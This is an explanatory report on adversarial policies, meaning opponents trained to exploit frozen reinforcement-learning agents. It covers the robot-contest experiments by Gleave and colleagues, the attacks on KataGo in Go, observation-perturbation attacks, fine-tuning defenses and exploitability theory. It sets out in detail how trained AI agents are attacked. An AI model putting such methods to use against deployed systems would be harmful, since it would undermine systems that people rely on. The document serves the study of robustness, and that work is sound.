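# Adversarial policies against reinforcement-learning agents that perform at human level

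## Agents that learn by playing, and the Go needed to follow the evidence

An adversarial policy is a way of acting that defeats one particular trained agent within the rules, mostly by drawing it into errors, but is not much good against other opponents. Researchers have found such policies even against agents that beat the best humans. In the best-known case, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to play KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. The opponent beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs. Understanding why this is odd requires knowing how a program becomes strong by playing against itself, and enough about Go to tell a blunder from a good move.

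### Learning from one's own games

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In the systems discussed here, the policy is usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that bring more reward more likely. A simulated robot might receive a small reward for every step forward, while a Go program receives one reward at the end of each game, for winning or losing.

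Go is also a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. A program can therefore learn by playing against current or past copies of itself, which is called self-play.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a simple form of reinforcement learning. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes how its policy network first learned to predict some 30 million moves by strong human players. At that stage, it won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older open-source program. It then played over a million games against earlier versions of itself. After a win, the algorithm made the network more likely to play the same way again, and after a loss less likely. Its win rate against Pachi rose to 85%.

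A network on its own picks moves without looking ahead, and Go is too large to search completely. Dean puts a game at around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which gives a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. A selective search guided by the network does work. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that most later Go programs copied. Its system, AlphaZero, starts from random play and uses no human games.

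AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy output, **p**, is a probability for each move. The value output, *v*, is an estimate of how the game will end, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. It starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at each step taking the move *c* with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the score as

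$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here *V(c)* is the average value of the positions the search has examined beyond that move, *P(c)* is the move's probability from the policy output, and *N(c)* is the number of times the search has tried the move. The first term favors moves that have turned out well so far. The second favors moves that the network rates as likely and that the search has not tried much. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds it, runs the network on it, and updates the averages along the path. After a fixed number of walks, the program generally plays the move the search has tried most often.

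The search depends heavily on the network. Suppose the search has made 600 walks from a position, 500 of them through a move to which the policy output gave a probability of 60%. The second term for that move is about 0.032. For an untried move with a probability of 0.1%, it is about 0.027. If the two moves otherwise look equally good, the search will follow the first a 501st time before it tries the second. This is how AlphaZero can search so few positions (80,000 a second in chess, against 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish) and still play well. It also means that the search can take a long time to correct a network that is badly wrong about a move.

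A program's visit count is the number of positions it examines in this way before each move. With one visit, the program does essentially no search and plays directly from its policy output. Changing the visit count is the usual way to make a Go program stronger or weaker without retraining it, and most of the Go results later in this report include a visit count.

Training closes the loop. The program plays both sides of a game, searching before every move. At the end it has the result *z* (+1, 0 or −1) and, for each position, the search's own distribution over moves, **π**. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

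$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value output toward the actual result. The second pulls the policy output toward the moves the search favored, and the third keeps the parameters small. A search normally finds better moves than the network alone, so a network trained to match the search improves, which in turn improves the next round of searches. The program also mixes random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise pass over and the games don't become too uniform.

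KataGo uses the same method with far less computation. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Part of the saving came from extra outputs that predict the final score and who will own each point of the board, so the network learns where it went wrong in a lost game as well as that it lost. Another part came from searching deeply on only a quarter of the turns (600 visits at first, later 1,000) and quickly on the rest. Each candidate network had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current network before replacing it.

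As Dean points out, the ideal value function would forecast results against a perfect opponent, but nobody has records of such games to train it on. AlphaGo's value function instead estimates the chance that the self-play policy would win against itself, and AlphaZero and KataGo likewise learn their values from games against themselves. A value output of +0.9 is therefore a forecast about games between players like the agent itself.

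### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 by 19 grid, with Black going first. Stones don't move once placed, but they are removed if captured. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Go programmers often use a set of ten rules that Tromp and Taylor condensed from the New Zealand rules in *The game of Go*, because programs need rules that leave nothing to judgment. Stones of one color that touch along the grid lines, not diagonally, form a connected group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group comes off the board. Connected stones benefit from sharing liberties, but they are also captured together, so a player can lose a group of fifty stones in a single move.

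A six-point board is enough to show this. The position below comes from *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a University of Alberta teaching note. B marks a black stone, W a white stone, and a dot an empty point.

```
     a  b  c
 1   .  B  .
 2   W  B  .
```

The white stone at a2 has one liberty, a1. If Black plays there, the stone has none left and Black removes it. White cannot save it by playing at a1 first, because the two white stones would then have no liberties and would be removed. (Many rule sets forbid such a move.) Go players call a stone like this dead, meaning that it is still on the board but its owner cannot keep it there against correct play.

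A group is alive when the opponent can never capture it. The standard way to make a group alive is to give it two eyes, which are empty spaces that the group encloses. To capture a group, the opponent must fill all its liberties, including those inside it. If the group has a single one-point eye, the opponent can fill the outside liberties first and then capture the group by playing in the eye. This fails against two separate eyes, because a stone played in either one has no liberties and captures nothing while the other eye is open. KataGo's published rules define a strict version of this idea, in which a group is "pass-alive" if no series of moves by the opponent could capture it even when its owner never replies.

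A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player then gets a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection that borders only their stones. White usually also gets a bonus, called komi, to make up for Black moving first. Komi is often 7.5 points, and the half point prevents ties.

On the six-point board, suppose both players pass at once. Black scores four points, for two stones and the two empty points in column c, and White scores one for its stone. The point a1 touches both colors and counts for nobody, so Black wins by three. If Black first captures the dead stone, all six points are Black's and the margin is six. Human players usually wouldn't bother, because they would agree that the stone was dead and remove it before counting. Under the computer rules, stones left on the board count, so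 a program has to capture dead stones before it passes. The first attack on KataGo exploited this difference. In the games that Wang and colleagues ran, the scoring automatically removed dead stones from inside pass-alive groups, but not stones that human players would simply agree were dead.

In a position called a ko, Black can capture a single stone, but White can then immediately capture the capturing stone and restore the earlier position. The players could repeat this forever, so the superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board. White must first play somewhere else, ideally making a threat so large that Black has to answer it, and may then retake. Long exchanges of this sort are called ko fights, and they can matter a good deal to the outcome of a game.

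Handicap stones, which are free black moves before White's first, make games between players of unequal strength more even. They also give a rough sense of how far ahead of humans the programs now are. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin had a two-stone handicap, which gave him an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Most people in the Go world had still expected Shin to lose.

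### What "superhuman" rests on

In a public test in March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles by Google DeepMind's count. The result was convincing, and it is still what most people have in mind when they say that machines surpassed humans at Go, but it measured AlphaGo's strength in only five games against one player.

Elo ratings pool many more games. The system gives each player a number, chosen so that the gap between two players' numbers predicts their results. If A's rating exceeds B's by *d* points, A's expected share of wins is

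$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Two players with equal Elo ratings are each expected to win half their games, and a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about ten games in eleven. The rating gap can also be estimated from results. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

Top programs rarely play serious even games against top humans, so a claim that a program is superhuman tends to rest on a chain of comparisons. Wang and colleagues start theirs with ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals while using 80,000 visits a move. They assume that it would beat the best living human at least 90% of the time, which puts its rating about 400 points above that player's, then 3845. They then estimate KataGo's rating from matches between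 programs. In one of these matches, the newest KataGo network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against an older KataGo network with 1,600 visits, a gap of about 820 points.

| KataGo's newest network at the time | Estimated Elo | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No search | about 2738 | weak professional |
| 8 visits | about 3063 | among the top 500 |
| 512 visits | about 4500 | over 600 points above the top player |

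By this estimate, KataGo passes the best humans at around 128 visits, a modest amount of search for a modern computer. The exact figures are uncertain because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a record of 20 wins and no losses is statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%. But the estimate for 512 visits is several hundred points above the best humans, and Shin's match supports the same conclusion. Nobody seriously disputes that KataGo with a normal amount of search is far stronger than any human at ordinary Go.

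A single rating per player can predict results only if strength carries over from one pairing to the next, so that a player who beats the professionals will also beat whoever the professionals beat. Wang and colleagues say that their estimate depends on this assumption. It works well enough for ordinary players, which is why rating systems are useful.

"Human level" here means results equal to those of skilled humans against ordinary opponents, and "superhuman" means better results against the same sort of opponents. Both describe average performance. The opponents behind the numbers were professionals, rival programs and earlier versions of the same program, nearly all of them trying to play good Go. People on public Go servers are a partial exception, since they can play a program repeatedly and adjust to its habits while the program stays the same, but they play far fewer games than the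 millions a learning algorithm can play. A 4–1 match and a rating of 4500 don't measure how a program would do against an opponent that plays that many games and tries only to beat that program, whether or not it plays good Go.

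## What an adversarial policy is

An existing learning algorithm can train an opponent to beat one particular program, as long as that program stays the same while the opponent learns. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in this form, named it and tested it on simulated robots. Later work, including the attacks on Go programs, mostly builds on their definition.

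### A game with one player frozen

The definition starts from a two-player Markov game, which is a general way to describe two agents acting in the same surroundings:

$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu))$$

The subscript α stands for the adversary, the agent the attacker controls, and ν for the victim, the trained agent under attack. *S* is the set of states, for example every way two robots can stand and move. *A* is the set of actions open to each player. The transition function *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions. *R* is each player's reward.

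Learning in such a game is hard when both players learn, because the best action for each depends on what the other does, and that keeps changing. Freezing the victim removes the difficulty. If its policy π_ν never changes, its behavior is one more regular feature of the surroundings, like gravity or the friction of the floor. The adversary then faces a single-agent problem with a transition function of its own. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, write this function as a sum over everything the victim might do:

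$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

Each possible reply by the victim counts in proportion to how often the victim would choose it. The reward function absorbs the victim in the same way. The adversary's new reward, R′_α(s, a_α, s′), is its old one with the victim's action drawn from π_ν. The attacker then looks for the policy π_α that makes the following as large as possible:

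$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, R'_\alpha\big(s^{(t)}, a_\alpha^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)}\big)\right]$$

The discount factor γ, which was 0.99 in the robot experiments, makes later rewards count slightly less.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the effect of freezing the victim. Suppose a frozen victim plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An adversary that always plays paper wins half its games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, it averages +0.25 a game. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.25. Because the victim never adapts, these averages stay fixed, and trial and error will lead the adversary to paper. An opponent that could adapt would beat this policy by switching to scissors.

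In a real attack, the adversary isn't given the victim's probabilities. Even an attacker who knows the rules or the physics perfectly doesn't know T_α, because the victim is part of it. The adversary therefore has to learn by playing, so the attack is an ordinary reinforcement-learning run with the victim as the opponent.

Gleave and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume the victim is frozen. Developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. An attacker with a copy of the frozen system can then practice against it for as long as they like.

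Attacks differ in what the attacker can find out about the victim. Gleave and colleagues assume black-box access: the attacker can observe the victim's actions in as many games as it likes, but cannot see the network's weights or internal activity. The Go attacks assume gray-box access. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) defines this as the ability to run the victim's network on any input, but not to read its weights or compute gradients, which would show how to change an input to get a different output. Gray-box access lets an adversary that searches ahead check how the victim's network would respond in positions that haven't come up yet. This access is easy to get in Go. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) notes that anyone can show a board position to a public Go program and get a move back. An attacker without gray-box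 access can practice on a similar program and hope that the victim has the same weakness.

Researchers don't use the labels consistently. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) use "grey-box" for an attacker who can train against a fixed victim but can't inspect its weights. The 2019 paper called a similar setting "black-box".

### The robot experiments

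Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, had trained the victims at OpenAI. They built several one-on-one contests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and trained agents by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. The agents at first earned small rewards for things like standing up and moving forward, but for most of the training only the result of the contest counted. Blockers learned to raise their arms, runners to duck past them, and penalty kickers to feint from side to side before shooting, though nobody had specifically rewarded these skills.

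Gleave and colleagues froze the finished agents, each of which had trained for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps (a timestep is one round of observing and acting). Each agent senses the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. The adversaries trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of their victims' training, using the same standard learning algorithm as the victims, Proximal Policy Optimization. They received a positive reward at the end of an episode for winning, a negative one for losing or drawing, and none for moving well. One training run took about eight hours on four processor cores. The full effort was larger because the researchers first tried 100 random combinations of algorithm settings, then ran each attack from five random starting points and reported the best adversary.

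| Game | Victim's task | Victims available | How the adversary did |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Run past a blocker to a finish line | 1 | Won 86% of episodes, against 47% for a normal blocker |
| Kick and Defend | Score a penalty against a goalkeeper | 3 | Beat most victims more often than normal goalkeepers did |
| Sumo Humans | Stay standing until the opponent falls | 3 | Very effective against one victim, worse than normal opponents against the other two |
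| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged bodies | 4 | Poorly |

The adversary in You Shall Not Pass drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up. The runner falls over without any contact, even though it can cope with a blocker that stands in its way and waves its arms. The goalkeeper in Kick and Defend doesn't stand up either, and neither adversary has learned to block or to save a penalty in any normal sense.

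The way the victims were trained probably made this easier. Bansal and colleagues gave a blocker 1,000 points for stopping the runner, but only if the blocker was still standing at the end, so the runner's training opponents had good reason to stay on their feet. Gleave and colleagues counted any failure by the runner to reach the line as a win for the blocker, which rewarded lying down, a tactic the rules had always allowed. There was only one trained runner to attack, so the best-known numbers in this literature, 86% and 47%, describe a single victim.

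The sumo results are much weaker. A wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the adversary can't throw itself on the floor. It learned instead to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of cases while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of the time, less than the best ordinary opponent did, so there is little sign that it found anything special. The attack seems much less effective when the adversary has to keep its own balance.

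### Why the adversary wins

Gleave and colleagues tested whether a prone robot beats a runner by being a physical obstacle. They built a "masked" runner, which uses the same network as the original but has its input for the opponent's position fixed at a typical starting pose. If the adversary won by tripping the runner, masking should not help the runner and might hurt it. But the masked runner won 99% of its episodes against the adversary. Masking did hurt the runner against a normal blocker, which won 78% of the time instead of 47%.

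A runner can beat this adversary by ignoring it and running. The original runner could have done this at any time, but it loses because of what it sees. Extra information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected performance, because the reasoner can disregard what doesn't help, but these networks evidently can't do that.

Another possibility is that the runner fails whenever its opponent does something unfamiliar. Gleave and colleagues tested this with two opponents, one that took random actions and one that applied no force to its joints. In You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, both won less than 1% of the time. The victims in those games can therefore handle strange behavior, and beating them takes an opponent optimized against them. The result is less clear in Kick and Defend, where the random and motionless goalkeepers won between 30% and 50% of episodes. Since the kicker often fails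 to score even against a goalkeeper that does nothing, at least some of the adversary's wins there probably came from ordinary misses.

The researchers also recorded the activity of the two hidden layers in a victim's network (128 numbers at each timestep) while it played a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model to that activity. They then used the model to measure how probable the victim's activity was when it played other opponents. The adversary caused the least probable activity. In plots of the same data, the activity it caused was also more spread out than the activity caused by random opponents.

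This fits the idea that the adversary pushes the network into states its training didn't prepare it for, but that can't be the whole explanation. The random opponent hardly ever won, yet it produced activity only slightly more probable than the adversary's. In Sumo Humans, even normal opponents from other training runs produced activity that was as unusual under the model as the random opponent's. Unusual internal activity appears to accompany the failure, but many unusual states are harmless, and the measurement doesn't identify the harmful ones.

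The last test concerned how much of the victim's input the adversary controls. Work on image classifiers suggests that inputs with more dimensions (more separate numbers) are easier to attack, because there are more ways to combine small influences. The adversary's joint positions make up 24 of the victim's input numbers in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, and the attack did far worse with the ants, which is consistent with this hypothesis. But four-legged bodies also differ from two-legged ones in other ways, most obviously in being harder to knock over.

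Czempin and Gleave made a cleaner comparison by attacking agents in Simple Push, a game on a two-dimensional plane in which one player tries to work out which of two landmarks is the other's target. The attack failed in the original game but succeeded when the players could also send each other one of 50 meaningless tokens, which gave each player more input from the other without changing how the game worked. In Laser Tag, a simple grid game, the attack worked without added tokens, though some victims resisted it. More input dimensions seem to help the attacker, but the attack can work with fewer than the robot results suggested.

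### Fine-tuning the victim

Since the adversary exploits gaps in the victim's training, an obvious remedy is to train the victim on the adversary. Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass for another 20 million timesteps. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. (Their paper gives the original rate as 86% in some places and 87% in others.)

A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. When a runner instead faced the adversary in half its training episodes and a normal blocker in the other half, it kept most of that ability, although the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%.

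The researchers then froze the improved runners and ran the attack again. It found new adversaries that won at least as often as the old one had, and that also beat the original runner. The first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, while the new ones lay on the ground and tripped it. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) takes this change as evidence that the fine-tuned runners were meaningfully more robust, since merely confusing them no longer worked. That seems fair, but the runners still lost often, because fine-tuning had protected them against the first adversary and not against new ones found by the same method.

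### What does not count as an adversarial policy

The attacker's objective is only to win against a particular frozen victim. The adversary doesn't have to be weak, strange or trainable with little compute, so a world champion who beat the victim would qualify. A more interesting definition of an adversarial policy needs a further condition, and the cases researchers have wanted to exclude help identify it.

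Most earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents altered what the agent sensed. MIT Technology Review describes work from 2017 in which changing a single pixel in the video input reliably made an agent lose at Pong. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal model in which the attacker replaces the true state with a false one close enough that the best action stays the same. Under the strongest such attack tested in the paper, a simulated running robot's score fell from its normal 5,048 to −213, and a four-legged robot's fell from 5,381 to −3,107.

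An attack that directly edits the victim's observations requires write access to its sensors, which an outsider rarely has. Other drivers can affect what a self-driving car's camera records, but they can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can place orders that show up in a rival program's data feed, but can't edit anyone else's orders. An adversarial policy stays within these limits because it changes what the victim observes only through its own actions. In the game You Shall Not Pass, the victim is a runner that receives the exact positions of the blocker's limbs, so a better sensor would not help it.

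In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues attacked Go programs with a method that falls in between. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that didn't change who was winning, usually inside territory that one side already controlled. They used KataGo, searching 800 positions a move, to check that the extra stones barely affected the winning chances and that the target program's next move was a serious mistake. Against four Go programs playing without search, adding two stones was enough in over 90% of games. Against KataGo searching 50 positions a move, the attack produced a losing move in 68% of 19 games. An average club player could often see these mistakes. Three amateurs who reviewed a sample recognized every error by the networks without search and 70% of the errors by programs with search.

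These are real blind spots, but it's not clear that an opponent could exploit them. Wang and colleagues object that somebody who can place stones for the other side has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign. They also note that KataGo's network takes recent moves as part of its input, so a planted stone implies that KataGo has just chosen a pointless move, which would hardly ever happen in its own games. Lan and colleagues' results support this second objection. The networks relied heavily on which move came last, and averaging the network's output over two different move orders cut the success of one-stone attacks on KataGo without search from 84% to 58%. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a program into the positions they found. An adversarial policy has to reach such positions through its own legal moves, while the victim chooses its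 own replies.

A stronger player is harder to rule out, because it uses only legal moves. Anyone could beat a given version of KataGo by training KataGo for longer or letting it search more, but this would show only that KataGo can still improve. Wang and colleagues therefore track how much computation the adversary uses in training and in play. Low computation isn't enough to identify an attack, since a better training method might one day produce a stronger Go program with a fraction of the computation, and they say they would hesitate to call that an attack. They also look for an opponent that loses to the victim but beats the adversary, because this suggests that the adversary depends on a specific weakness in the victim rather than on general skill.

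A true case, then, has three marks:

- The adversary wins by legal play alone.
- It costs much less to train and run than a strong player would.
- It loses to players whom the victim beats.

Odd behavior doesn't make a policy adversarial. The random and motionless robots behaved at least as oddly as the adversaries and mostly lost. A victim's failure also proves little without a comparison to baselines like these. In games for teams of cooperating agents, some attacks take over one member to make the others fail. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that having one member act at random can already raise the failure rate severely, so the team may fail simply because it is missing a player.

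The robot adversaries clearly play legally, and they took little compute to train. They fit the third mark less neatly, because the player that beats the adversary in You Shall Not Pass is a contrived one, a "masked" victim that cannot see its opponent. The results still form a loop: the adversary beats the victim, the victim narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the masked victim, and the masked victim beats the adversary. In Go, the players who beat the adversary are ordinary human amateurs.

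The amount of training an adversary needs also varies. In Laser Tag, Czempin and Gleave's adversaries needed on average almost 15 million timesteps to overtake their victims, about 60% of the 25 million the victims had trained for. At that ratio, the shorter training is no longer good evidence of a special weakness, so the evidence has to come from how the adversary does against other opponents.

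An adversarial policy need not be hard to notice. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) points out that the robot adversaries are so conspicuous that they can be recognized from a still image. It proposes attacks in which the adversary only partly controls an agent, with a budget that limits how far the agent departs from its normal behavior. Whether an attack is noticeable matters to an operator who could step in, but the victim can't use that information because its policy is frozen.

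The marks of an adversarial policy also work best in zero-sum games, which is why Gleave and colleagues stuck to them. In driving, where everyone mostly wants to avoid a crash, even an ideal policy may be exploitable. A car that always brakes for someone cutting in is probably driving correctly, but a malicious driver can delay it by cutting in repeatedly. In a purely cooperative game, an adversary can ruin the result just by refusing to help. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) addresses this by adding a condition. The adversary still tries to minimize the victim's payoff, but its policy must be a best response to some possible partner, meaning that it would play as well as possible with that partner. This should exclude plain sabotage, because sabotage isn't a best response to any partner.

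### How good were the victims?

Gleave and colleagues called their victims state of the art, which was true among simulated robots learning to compete. But Bansal and colleagues never compared the agents with humans, and Wang and colleagues describe them as well below human performance. That description seems right, since a victim trying to reach a finish line could fall over because its opponent was lying on the ground some distance away, which a person would not do.

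That leaves a mundane explanation for the whole result, which is that the agents were not very good yet. Balance on two legs is fragile, and Wang and colleagues note that in these games an adversary can often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions. Bansal and colleagues had noticed that agents trained for a long time could overfit to their opponents, doing well against those and badly against opponents from a different training run, and suggested training against a varied pool instead. On this view, an adversarial policy is a quick way to find the weaknesses in an unfinished agent, and more training would fix them.

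Some of the evidence counts against this. The agents beat a range of normal opponents, and in three of the four games they almost never lost to random or motionless ones. They had also trained through self-play, which is supposed to expose an agent to opponents that look for its weaknesses. But this evidence doesn't show how a really competent agent would have done.

Although the hardware has improved, it is still difficult to tell in a robot contest whether an opponent has found a hidden flaw in a capable player or just beaten a clumsy robot. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, had a real four-legged robot play a touchdown game against a human, in which falling, leaving the field or causing a collision meant an immediate loss. A robot trained with their method, which trains a separate safety controller first, learned to feint past the human and score. Robots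 trained with more standard methods ran off the field while turning, collided with the human or fell over while giving chase. Wang and colleagues chose Go largely because clumsiness can't plausibly explain a loss by a program that beats every professional.

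## Why a strong player can be easy to exploit

A player can beat almost everyone and still have one opponent it nearly always loses to. In game theory, a player's exploitability measures how badly it does against the opponent best able to beat it. The usual methods for training strong game-playing programs don't minimize exploitability directly, and in a game as large as Go nobody can compute it exactly.

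### The best possible opponent

The best response to a fixed policy is the policy that scores highest against it. For the earlier rock-paper-scissors victim, which chose rock half the time, the best response is to play paper every time, and the victim then loses an average of 0.25 per game.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability one third. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same average result, called the value of the game. A player who follows an equilibrium policy gets at least that value on average, whatever the opponent does.

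Exploitability is the distance from this guarantee. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

$$\operatorname{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

Here π₁ and π₂ are the agent's policies as first and second player, and *J* is the first player's average return. The formula gives the best possible opponent's average winnings when that opponent plays half its games in each seat. For the rock-heavy player, the value is (0.25 − (−0.25)) / 2 = 0.25. For a player who always chooses rock it is 1, the maximum, and for an equilibrium player it is 0.

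The equilibrium player is safe, but it only breaks even against everyone, including players who always choose scissors. The rock-heavy player wins an average of 0.25 a game from them, so it would finish ahead in a tournament full of scissors players. Unlike exploitability, a player's ranking depends on who enters the tournament.

An average win rate can also hide a bad pairing almost completely. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against each of 99 opponents and 3% against the hundredth. Its overall win rate is (99 × 95 + 3) / 100 = 94.08%. If we treat the field as a single opponent, the drop from 95% to 94.08% is about 31 Elo points, which a developer could dismiss as noise. But an attacker who knew about the hundredth opponent would use it in every game, and the agent would then win only 3% of the time.

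Computing exploitability exactly requires finding the best response, which is infeasible in Go because the game has about 10^172 possible positions. But any adversary gives a lower bound, because the best possible opponent does at least as well. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and colors are assigned at random so that neither player has an advantage, the value of the game is 0.5. Wang and colleagues' adversary won roughly 97.3% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. At that win rate, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.973 − 0.5 = 0.473, out of a possible 0.5, subject to sampling error from the finite number of games. A failed attack doesn't show that exploitability is low, since a better one might still succeed.

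### Where self-play falls short

Self-play seems to be the right cure for exploitability, because a program that keeps playing itself should keep finding its own weaknesses. An idealized version does work. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. Facing that average means facing an opponent who picks one of the earlier policies at random before each game. Starting from constant rock, rock-paper-scissors goes like this:

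| Round | New policy | Average so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 |

In round 4, paper and scissors do equally well, and the table shows scissors. As the rounds continue, the average policy approaches an equilibrium and its exploitability approaches zero. The individual policies never improve, because each always plays the same move and loses every game to the move that beats it.

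Suppose each new policy trains only against the latest one. Rock is replaced by paper, paper by scissors, and scissors by rock again. Every policy beats its predecessor in every game, so a developer who tracks only that result sees constant progress while the policies repeat the same cycle. KataGo originally tested each new network in a match against the current one, which wouldn't detect such a cycle either. Real training algorithms change a policy gradually instead of jumping to a best response, but Rudolph and colleagues note that in games with hidden information, the usual algorithms still tend to cycle, diverge or behave chaotically.

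A strong Go program is more likely to be exploitable because self-play covers too little of the game than because it plays predictably. Suppose a kind of position comes up once in ten million games between copies of a program. KataGo's original training run had 4.2 million games, so it would probably never have met that position. A mistake there would not have hurt its results in self-play, but an adversary that knew how to reach the position could exploit the mistake in every game. Predictability matters more in rock-paper-scissors, where players choose at the same moment and a predictable player always loses to someone. Go players take turns and see the whole board, so a perfect player could pick one best move in every position and never need to randomize.

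Wang and colleagues expect self-play to find and fix the easy exploits, leaving the ones that are hard to find. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) attribute adversarial policies in general to self-play's inability to guarantee an equilibrium in a finite amount of training. They also argue that computing an equilibrium is intractable, but this applies to games with more than two players or partly shared interests. Efficient methods exist for two-player zero-sum games that are small enough to write out in full, but Go is far too large for that.

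### Do games become more transitive with skill?

In a non-transitive game, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. In 2019 Balduzzi and colleagues showed that self-play can fail to make progress in such games. Whether this matters for very strong players depends on the skill level at which the cycles occur. If they occur only among mediocre players, a program might struggle with them early in training but stop being affected by them as it improves.

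In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's strength, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of that strength beat each other in cycles. They hypothesized that the middle is very wide because there are many ways to play moderately well, and that the top is narrow because there are few ways to play almost perfectly. The bottom is narrow too, since it is hard to lose to everybody.

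"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, the players first use their moves as a code to identify themselves to each other. Each then looks up which of them is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose. The length of the cycle depends on how much the players can communicate before the result is settled. Tic-tac-toe allows only 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. No sensible person would play like this, so the proof establishes that Go is highly non-transitive somewhere, but not that the cycles are confined to weak play.

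The evidence for that comes from sampling. For most of the nine real games they studied, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents from standard search algorithms, varying the amount of search and the random seed. Some agents were trying to lose. The researchers computed the equilibrium mixture of all the agents and called those in it the top cluster, then removed them and repeated the process on the rest. The clusters were largest in the middle, as predicted. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 human game records of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most non-transitivity at middling skill.

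This is decent evidence about ordinary players, but it has little bearing on adversaries. The Go experiment used a 3 by 3 board, and even there the strongest level needed some diversity of styles. More importantly, none of the sampled agents had trained to beat one particular opponent, and most people playing xiangqi online don't train that way either.

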